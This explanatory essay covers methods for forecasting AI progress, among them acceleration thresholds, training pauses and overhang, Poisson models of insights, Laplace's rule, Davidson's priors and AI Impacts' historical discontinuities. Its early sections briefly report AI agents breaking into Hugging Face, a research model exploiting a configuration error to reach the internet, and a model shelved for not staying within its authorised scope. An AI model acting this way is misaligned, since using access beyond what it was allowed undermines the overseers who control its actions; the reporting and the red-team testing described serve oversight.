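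Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. As of August, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's range for the acceleration includes values well below twofold,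 so the measurement is consistent with either view.

Cotra also writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A doubling over one year does not by itself show that the acceleration will compound. It will compound only if the gains from each new model stay large enough to satisfy the feedback condition and no bottleneck gets in the way. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, and that this outcome is "not inevitable".

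### Faster progress and pauses in calendar time

The duration integral converts a change in speed into a change in date. Suppose an outcome is ten years of progress away at today's speed. The first four years' worth of progress happens at today's speed, the next four at twice that speed and the last two at four times that speed. These stages take 4, 2 and 0.5 calendar years, so the outcome arrives after 6.5 years. If all progress stops for one year, it arrives after 7.5 years. The delay is the same whenever the pause happens, even though a year at the fastest speed would have brought four times as much progress as a year at today's speed.

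AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered models on their way to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

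OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models altogether, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. On 1 October, the company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

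The two-week and 11-day pauses would have delayed OpenAI's progress by less than a month even if they had stopped it completely. But some useful work continued. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. Anthropic's partial pause did not stop it from producing new models. It finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October.

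Other delays come from outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Losing a data centre slows progress for longer than a short break in training does, because it reduces available compute for years.

### Overhang

A pause may delay the outcome by less than its own length if other inputs keep accumulating. Such a stock of unused resources is usually called an overhang. In the ten-year example, suppose that a one-year pause follows the first stretch and that chip factories keep working throughout. If the extra hardware then raises the speed on the middle stretch from 2 to 3, that stretch takes 16 months instead of 24. The outcome arrives after about 6.8 years, four months later than it would have without the pause.

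Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme formula for capability that shows how this could happen:

$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

Here $T$ is training compute, and better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose $A$ and $T$ both start at 1, so capability is 1. If a ban on larger training runs holds $T$ at 1 while researchers raise $A$ to 4, capability stays at 1. When the ban ends and a company trains with four times the compute, capability rises to 16 at once. If the ban had also stopped research on algorithms, the same training run would have raised capability only to 4.

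An overhang can also build up when hardware grows before algorithmic improvements are found. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One that cuts the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three today might cut it by a factor of 100 if researchers found it later and used it with far more compute. The extra compute would also make the improvement easier to find, because even a clumsy first version would show an advantage. On this argument, a pause in algorithmic research would lose much of its effect after it ended if hardware had kept growing in the meantime.

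The argument is weaker when a pause covers compute. Forethought expects algorithms to improve more slowly when compute is fixed, because much of their past improvement depended on larger training runs. If so, a firm cap on the size of training runs would slow AI progress more than earlier estimates implied. Forethought calls its conclusions uncertain, partly because the evidence is much better for the first stage of training than for later stages such as reinforcement learning.

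Money also limits how much companies can catch up after a pause. They buy chips with revenue from earlier models and with investment that depends on expected revenue. Cunningham and colleagues think that even minor frictions in releasing models would slow revenue and further scaling. A long pause could therefore reduce chip orders, leaving less hardware available at the end than the trend would suggest. Some work also has to happen in sequence. A team that needs the result of one training run to design the next cannot run both at once to make up for a lost year.

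The pauses of 2026 were too short and too partial to show which effect is stronger. If progress catches up after a pause, the pause still delays the positions that come soon after it, but the world crosses the later ones faster than it otherwise would have. This is a bad trade if the later positions are where step risk grows with speed.

### Laboratory dates and release dates

A laboratory can have a capability for months before the public can use it, so forecasters have to specify which date they are predicting. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the company was shelving the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision delayed public access to the model's abilities but did not change the date when OpenAI first had them.

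The laboratory date is the right one for measuring research feedback, because a company's researchers can work with a new model before any customer does. The acceleration METR described at Anthropic, for example, came from unreleased internal models. The release date usually matters more for effects on jobs or ordinary businesses.

Public data can therefore miss a change in speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by one step up when Mythos arrived, with no other change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. The internal model that finished training in July was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months later. At twice the old speed, a three-month delay hides what used to be six months of progress.

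A change in the delay between laboratory and release also distorts the apparent speed of progress. If the delay grows from two months to eight over a year, the public sees only six months of laboratory progress in that year. Someone who dates progress by public releases would conclude that the pace had halved, even if it had stayed the same in the laboratory.

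## Waiting for insights: models of progress in discrete steps

Some technologies depend on a few insights that researchers cannot schedule. A forecaster then has to estimate how many insights are still missing and how often somebody finds one. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which insights arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate.

### A staircase with random steps

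Suppose a technology needs $k$ more insights, which arrive at an average rate of $r$ a year. The wait for each one averages $1/r$ years, and the total wait $T$ has the mean and standard deviation

$$E[T] = \frac{k}{r}, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(T) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{r}$$

The technology arrives within $t$ years if at least $k$ insights turn up in that time. The probability of this is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-rt}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(rt)^i}{i!}$$

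If four insights are missing and one arrives every five years on average ($k = 4$, $r = 0.2$), the mean wait for all four is 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10 years. In ten years, two insights arrive on average, and the chance of at least four is 14%. The chance that all four arrive within 20 years is 57%. This is more than half because a few very long waits pull the mean above the median, which is 18.4 years.

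In any single history, the number of insights repeatedly stays flat for some years and then rises by one. After ten years, there is a 14% chance that researchers have found none, 27% one, 27% two, 18% three and 14% four or more. The average across histories rises in a straight line, by 0.2 insights a year, because the steps come at different times in different histories. A smooth forecast curve is therefore compatible with the jumpy movement that Kristoffersson and Shovelain expect.

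The number of steps also determines how predictable the date is. If a technology needs 100 small insights, arriving at five a year, the mean wait is still 20 years but the standard deviation is only two. If it needs a single insight, arriving at a rate of 0.05 a year, the standard deviation is 20 years. The single-insight technology has a 22% chance of arriving within five years, compared with 2% for the one that needs four insights and practically zero for the one that needs 100.

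### An unknown number of steps

Forecasters rarely know how many insights are missing. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 10, and one still arrives every five years on average. The chance that the technology arrives within ten years is 86% if one insight is enough, 14% if it takes four and almost zero if it takes ten, so the overall chance is 34%. The three possibilities average five insights, so the mean wait is 25 years.

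Compared with a forecaster who is sure that four insights are missing, this one expects a longer wait on average but considers arrival within ten years more than twice as likely. Their medians are almost equal, at 18.4 and 18.8 years. Two people can therefore agree on the median date and still disagree about whether to prepare for the technology this decade.

Most of the 34% comes from the possibility that one insight is enough. If the forecaster raised the probability of needing only one from a third to a half and split the rest equally between four and ten, the ten-year chance would rise to 47%. Changing the largest possible number of insights from ten to 100 would hardly affect the ten-year chance but would raise the mean wait from 25 years to 175.

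### Gaps and breakthroughs

If a forecaster knows both the rate and the number of missing insights, a long gap gives no information about when the next insight will come. After ten years without one, the four missing insights will still take another 20 years on average, so the expected arrival date is ten years later than it was at the start. At a rate of 0.2 insights per year, about one gap in seven lasts more than ten years, and almost one in five lasts less than a year. A long gap or a cluster of discoveries can therefore happen without any change in the rate.

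When the rate of insights is uncertain, a long gap without an insight is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 a year. Four insights would take an average of 40 years at the lower rate and 13 at the higher one, so the expected wait is 27 years. A ten-year gap has a 37% chance at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one. After such a gap, the probability of the lower rate rises to 88%, and the expected remaining wait for all four insights rises to 37 years.

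An insight after only one year would have the opposite effect. The forecaster should then put 71% on the higher rate, and the expected remaining wait would fall from 27 to 16 years. About seven years of that 11-year drop come from having one fewer insight to find, and the other four from the higher estimate of the rate.

But a breakthrough can also make the expected date later. In the earlier example, the technology needs 1, 4 or 10 insights, and the mean wait is 25 years. If an insight arrives and the technology does not, this rules out the most hopeful case, in which one insight was enough. Three or nine more are needed, with equal probability, so the mean wait rises to 30 years even though the technology is one insight closer.

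### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a small research group, applied this approach to AI by listing major technical insights in the field's history. According to Epoch AI, the model uses discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a 1997 neural-network design for processing sequences such as speech and text. The group fitted a straight line to the insights discovered since 1945. Users of the model then enter a guess at what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

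Suppose a forecaster in 2020 thinks that researchers have found 60% of the insights needed for AGI. If the count rose steadily from zero in 1945, the first 60% took 75 years and the remaining 40% will take 50, so AGI arrives in 2070. If researchers have found 90%, it arrives in 2028, and if they have found 10%, it arrives in 2695. The forecaster doesn't need to know the total number of insights.

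Users who don't want to guess the fraction can use a Pareto distribution, which keeps some probability on very large totals. If researchers have found $n$ insights so far, the probability that AGI needs more than $x$ in total is $(n/x)^a$, where a smaller exponent $a$ gives more weight to large totals. At a constant rate of discovery, the number of insights is proportional to the time spent looking for them, so

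$$P(\text{no AGI within } t \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{T_0}{T_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

where $T_0$ is the number of years since 1945. Both the number of insights and their rate cancel out. In this version, the list matters only as evidence that progress has been steady since about 1945.

Epoch AI's review, which uses data from October 2022, gives the model's probability of AGI as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median beyond the year 3000. Epoch AI interpolated some of the figures in its comparison. With an exponent of 0.22 and a starting date of 2020, the formula gives similar probabilities of 3%, 7% and 15%, and a median around the year 3700. That exponent is a reconstruction, not the Median Group's own figure, but it helps explain the late median because it implies a 60% chance that researchers have found less than a tenth of the insights they need. With an exponent of 1, that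 chance would be 10% and the median would be 2095.

The model relies on people counting insights consistently. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but leave the date unchanged if it removed the same share of past and future insights. The date does change if the standard drifts over time. A discovery's importance can take decades to become clear, so recent years can seem to have produced few insights. But people also know recent work in more detail, and may count three insights where they would count one in work from the 1950s. They could also disagree about whether the Transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, is one insight or a combination of several older ones.

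The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, and Epoch AI gives reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. If researchers found the easiest insights first, later ones will take longer, and if investment in research keeps growing, insights will come sooner. In the research equation, these are the effects of $\beta$ and $S$. Suppose the remaining insights would take 50 years at today's rate. If the rate grows by 5% a year, they take 25 years. If it falls by 1% a year, they take 69, and if it falls by 2% a year, researchers never find them all.

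A historical list may be too short to show which of these is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it contains 16 insights from the first 40 years and 24 from the next 40. The rate seems to have risen by half, but a constant rate would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. When Epoch AI's staff compared five explicit models, they gave the Median Group's model an average weight of only 3%.

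### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

If only the elapsed time matters, a forecaster can drop the list of insights and ask what several decades without success imply about the next few years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked a similar question about the sun: if it has risen on each of $N$ days so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? His rule of succession gives the probability of success on the next trial as

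$$\frac{S+1}{N+2}$$

where $S$ is the number of successes in $N$ trials. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 were equally likely at first. The result is the same as counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure in addition to the real trials.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI. He counted 64 failed years between 1956, when the field of AI began at a conference at Dartmouth, and 2020. The chance of success in the 65th year is then 1/66. After $n$ failures, the chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is $m/(n+m+1)$. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, this is 16/81, or about 20%.

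Laplace's rule gives different answers for different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One counts the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 9%.

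To remove the problem, Sevilla and Erdil treat the events as a Poisson process with an unknown rate $\lambda$, and give each possible rate an initial weight proportional to $1/\lambda$. This weighting stays the same whether time is in days or years. After $S$ events in $T$ years, the chance of no event in the next $t$ years is

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

With $S = 0$, this would make an event impossible, so they add one imaginary success and use an exponent of −1. They recommend adding it in other cases too, unless the observation period starts with the first recorded event. That event was certain to be in the data, so it gives no information about the rate, and removing it cancels out the imaginary success.

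They try the formula on Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above. The last three happened in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Counting from the 2010 earthquake leaves two informative events in the 12 years to 2022, which gives a 62% chance of another before 2030. Using the last 14 earthquakes, going back to 1906, gives 56%.

For AGI, with 64 years of failure and 16 years ahead, the formula gives 1 − 64/80, or 20%, whatever unit of time is used. This is the Median Group's Pareto formula with an exponent of 1 and a starting date of 1956. It always gives a 50% chance that the wait will grow to twice its current length. Davidson shows that this can be badly wrong, using the example of a building that has stood for one month. The formula gives a 50% chance that somebody will knock it down within another month, although most buildings last far longer. Sevilla and Erdil warn of the same problem when the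 observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### The first-trial probability

The same problem affects AGI. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a first-trial probability $p_1$, his estimate of how likely the first year of effort was to succeed. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

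$$\frac{1}{1/p_1 + n/v}$$

where $v$ is the number of imaginary successes and determines how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 with one imaginary success, to 1/110 with ten and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds values between 0.5 and 1 most reasonable and mostly uses 1. The chance of success within the next $m$ trials is then

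$$\frac{m}{(1/p_1 - 1) + n + m}$$

His preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, this gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%, by 2036.

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI to other kinds of project. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved in a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, he takes a 25% chance of success within 100 years as a cautious estimate for AGI, which implies 1/300. Open mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. Only about two past technologies may have changed work and society as much as AGI would, which suggests the figure should be below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

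Failure lowers an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the 64 failures cut the yearly chance by more than half, to 1/114. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, they cut it only to 1/1,064. In this model, the decades of failure alone could not justify a 2021 forecast that gave AGI a 1% chance by 2036. The forecaster must also have thought from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

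### Years, researchers or computation

A trial need not be a year. Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far as a trial, or each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. His estimates for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, depend heavily on this choice:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
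| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Counting researcher-years doubles the central estimate because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson assumes that the 4% estimate suits a field whose accumulated research grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of American researchers since 1930. He assumes that AI research grew as fast as the number of AI papers, about 11% a year, so each year of it counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 past years become about 159, and the 16 future ones about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

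With Laplace's initial 50%, the same change of clock would make no difference, since 40/(1 + 159 + 40) is again 20%. The past failures and the future attempts both increase two and a half times, so their effects cancel out. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 299 in the denominator stays the same, so the additional attempts matter more than the additional failures.

Davidson treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial because of the research equation. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is positive, the level of technology is proportional to a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% increase improves the technology by the same percentage. He assumes that each such improvement has the same chance of producing AGI. Counting each researcher-year as a trial would imply much faster progress. With Laplace's initial 50%, it would give a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, because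 a fast-growing field can do more research in the next 16 years than in its whole history. Sevilla and Erdil's formula doesn't solve this problem, because changing from years to months multiplies the past and the future by the same factor, while changing from years to researcher-years multiplies the future by a larger factor.

To use computation as the measure, Davidson has to convert between research and the computation used in training runs. In an analysis by OpenAI, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This gives a probability of 7% by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs \$100 million, and 13% if it costs \$100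 billion. The central estimate of 15% also includes higher estimates based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in 30 years. Some of these exclude all failures from before computers were powerful enough.

The 13% estimate comes from assuming about 21 doublings of computation in 16 years. If training compute instead kept doubling every six months, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it has been, there would be 32 doublings, and the same calculation would give about 18%.

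Davidson gives each of the three clocks an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then lowers the weight of versions that gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 figure falls to 1% with more cautious inputs and rises to 18% with more aggressive ones.

### Several breakthroughs and missing evidence

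In Davidson's basic model, AGI was more likely in the first year of research than in any later year. In the staircase model, the yearly chance rises over time. If four insights are missing and one arrives every five years on average, the yearly chance of completion starts at zero and reaches about 4% after ten years without success and about 9% after 20. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor makes the related objection that technology presumably improves over time, so later attempts should have a better chance than earlier ones.

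Davidson tests how much this matters by supposing that AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, each with its own first-trial probability. He keeps the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. Requiring more breakthroughs makes early success less likely but raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% with one to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. The difference is small because the model assumes only that at least one breakthrough was still missing in 2020, and there may have been only one left.

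Knowing how many breakthroughs are missing would matter much more. If Laplace's rule applies to each one separately and researchers have looked for all of them since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures depend on the breakthroughs being independent. Even if researchers had made 997 out of 1,000, the last three would be no easier in the model.

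Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that Davidson's method makes little sense when a forecaster knows what fraction of the way to a goal researchers have come. The Median Group tried to use such a fraction, while Davidson deliberately avoids it. His method suits someone who knows how long people have tried, how much they have put in and that they have not yet succeeded. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking*, a reader objects that research has no clear-cut "first trial", so the probability that it succeeds is meaningless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need, and that other reasonable ways would give similar results. He admits that his argument for this is not conclusive.

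There is little evidence on how well these rules predict real discoveries. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs in practice* proposes a test on unsolved mathematical conjectures. The plan is to count how many of the conjectures have been solved after three, five and ten years and compare the counts with the rule's predictions. Davidson would like to test his method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important.

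Davidson's 8% dates from March 2021 and leaves out everything researchers knew at the time about the abilities of AI systems. For readers confident that AGI would not arrive by 2025, he calculated 4.6% by 2036, which is lower mainly because only 11 years would remain instead of 16. This adjustment accounts for the absence of AGI but not for how far AI improved in those years or the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, both of which could raise the estimate. Later models, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecast intermediate milestones like the full automation of coding, so their users can revise a forecast without waiting to see whether AGI arrives.

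## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

A model in which progress comes in steps needs evidence on how large the steps usually are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for this evidence in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers trends as different as the height of buildings and the power of explosives.

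### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived. In its own example, a trend stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, and they took five, so the jump is 95 years. In general, its size is

$$J = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

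where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the levels before and after the advance, $t_0$ and $t_1$ their dates, and $r$ the previous growth per year. For an exponential trend, the logarithms of the levels take the place of the levels, and $r$ is the growth rate. If the researchers had read the 2 units a year as exponential growth of a third of a percent, the same advance would be a jump of 81 years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed, so a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has not jumped. The group records jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend, because a point can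 be far from the best-guess line without being very surprising when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

Jumps are measured in years of progress at the old rate, so the same improvement makes a bigger jump in a slow field than in a fast one. If a technology doubles every 50 years, a sudden tenfold gain puts it 166 years ahead of its trend. If it doubles every six months, as training compute has done, the same gain puts it only 20 months ahead, and a ten-year jump would require a millionfold gain.

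### What AI Impacts found

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, since some events caused jumps in more than one trend. On average, these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. They happened about once per thousand years of trend, which would give a typical trend a 2% chance of one in the next 20 years. That rate includes long stretches of early history with poor data. Most of the 88 jumps came after 1800, although Grace (2020) cautions in *Discontinuous progress in history* that better records may be part of the reason.

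Jumps are probably less common in ordinary trends than in this sample, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward for examples and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then investigated some of those for which it could find data. Suppose, for illustration, that the 38 trends came from a pool of 380 comparable ones and that the search found every trend with a large robust jump. The true share would then be 12 in 380, or 3%, rather than the 32% in the sample. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The true rate could still be higher, because the group examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

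### Bombs, telegraphs and particle accelerators

In 1940, the best explosive was less than twice as effective as TNT by weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of modeling the earlier trend. AI Impacts attributes the jump to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones.

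Nuclear weapons may not have been a jump in explosive energy per dollar. Making one more bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki cost about \$16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost a little over \$10,000. Spreading the development costs over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to about \$111,000. The evidence is weak, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

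AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a possible explanation. People search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. The wider sample fits this idea. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day, averaged 0.3. Forecasters should therefore expect more jumps when they track an impressive feature than when they track overall performance.

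The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of 140-character messages 2,085 years ahead of its trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*. The cable took more than 16 hours to transmit a greeting from Queen Victoria and failed after six weeks. A better cable in 1866 made another jump, of 1,335 years, for messages of the same length. A ship would still have been faster than the first cable for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

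The choice of route also helps to explain the size of the jump. Telegraphs already worked on land, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until somebody laid a cable. Aeroplanes caused a similar jump in 1919, when the first non-stop flight across the ocean was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but none of this showed in the transatlantic record until their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed. A forecaster who tracked the range of planes as well as the record could have seen the jump coming.

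Particle accelerators show no jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) tracks particle energy, the energy available in collisions and the Lorentz factor, which measures how strongly relativity affects a moving particle. Each follows a single exponential trend. So an area of fundamental physics can progress smoothly for decades, and the nuclear jump is not typical of the subject. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in its two AI cases, chess programs and image recognition.

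### Ships and the shape of the curve

Whether a technology has jumped ahead of its trend can depend on which curve the researcher extends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) examines the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. Capacity jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times, if the trend is assumed to be linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards. The largest jump was 77 years, made by HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled ship of 1860.

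The same data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a finite date:

$$\text{capacity} = \left(\frac{1}{c\,t + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $t$ is the year, and $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the data. With this curve, no battleship is more than ten years early, and the Warrior is only nine years early. Part of the change comes from the curve's shape. The curve reaches infinity in about 1869, so it predicts a ship of any size by then, and a ship built in 1860 can't be more than about nine years ahead of it.

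The Great Eastern, a civilian liner launched in 1858, shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the choice of trend curve. The ship had about six times the volume of any other. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend for battleships but 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the most that curve allows. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere independently checked the ship by length instead of volume and found that other ships took 41 years to match it.

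The hyperbola removes the jumps from the past, but it would have predicted the future poorly. It implied infinitely large ships in 1869, whereas nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899. The exponential trend erred in the other direction, implying a wait of centuries for a ship as large as the Great Eastern. The size of a jump is always relative to a forecast that people could have made at the time, and someone in 1858 had no sure way to choose between the two curves.

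### A higher level or a steeper slope

An advance can raise a technology's level, its later rate of improvement, or both. In our example, going from 600 to 800 units changes the level, while going from 2 to 4 units a year changes the rate. A change in the rate may have little effect at first and a far larger one later.

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s sharply raised the record for that temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) follows the record from 1911, when it was about 4 kelvin, or 4 degrees above absolute zero. It was still below 30 kelvin in the mid-1980s, and the accepted theory appeared to rule out anything much higher. Then researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin in 1986, and another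 that did so at 93 kelvin the following year.

The second ceramic raised the record by 58 kelvin. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that gain would have taken 141 years. It took one, so the record jumped 140 years ahead of its trend. For the years from 1986 on, AI Impacts fits a new trend of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the earlier rate. A further 57 kelvin would take ten years at the new rate, compared with 139 at the old one.

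Jumps and changes of slope often go together. Grace found a fairly sharp change of slope in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. She calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and the method may produce some of the overlap. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster period. It therefore measures the first two points against the old, slower rate, and they can easily register as jumps.

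A technology's rate of progress can also change without a large jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards, yet no record was ten years ahead of a straight line fitted to all the records. Western Europe's output of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. AI Impacts also measured a jump in output after the press, but it was not much bigger than others in nearby centuries, so the faster growth is the clearer effect.

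### After the jump

How far a 95-year jump brings later milestones forward depends on the progress that follows. Suppose the technology in AI Impacts' example jumps to 800 units in year 5. If progress then continues at 2 units a year, the technology reaches 1,000 units in year 105, which is 95 years early. If progress instead stops until the old trend catches up in year 100, the technology reaches 1,000 in year 200, as it would have done without the jump.

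| After year 5 | Year in which the trend reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|
| A lull until the old trend catches up | 200 |
| Growth at the old rate from 800 | 105 |
| Growth from 800 at 14 times the old rate | 12 |

The first two dates differ by 95 years, the size of the jump. The last row uses the change of slope in superconductors. All three forecasters would give the same date for a threshold of 750, because the jump crosses it in year 5 instead of year 75.

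Some jumps were followed by a lull and others by continued growth. After the pyramids, people built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years. The ship Great Eastern kept its size record for some forty years, and one reason may be that it was bigger than its customers needed. Its first voyage brought in \$120,000, when its owners had expected \$700,000. It seems reasonable to expect a lull after a jump that came from unusual spending on one project, and continued growth after a discovery that others can build on, as they did with the new ceramics.

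Even then, the faster growth may not last. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies a 27-year plateau in superconducting temperature that began in 1988. The slope of 5.7 kelvin a year is therefore an average over a very uneven path, with much of the rise in the first two years. Lasers and other new light sources raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years. Across 11 data series, the group counted 18 plateaus, with an average length of 21 years. It identified them by eye, and many did not follow a jump.

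In preliminary, unpublished work, AI Impacts researchers also compared the lull with growth from the new level. A large advance did not seem to affect the later percentage rate of progress, which would favour growth from the new level. But their dataset was small and they did no rigorous statistics, so a forecaster still has good reason to put some probability on all three rows of the table.

### The dispute over lumpiness

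Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The fewer advances a technology needs, the harder its arrival date is to predict. The economist Robin Hanson applies this to human-level AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average, he says, its chance of arriving next year is 1 in 200 if it depends on a single discovery and practically zero if it depends on a great many small advances.

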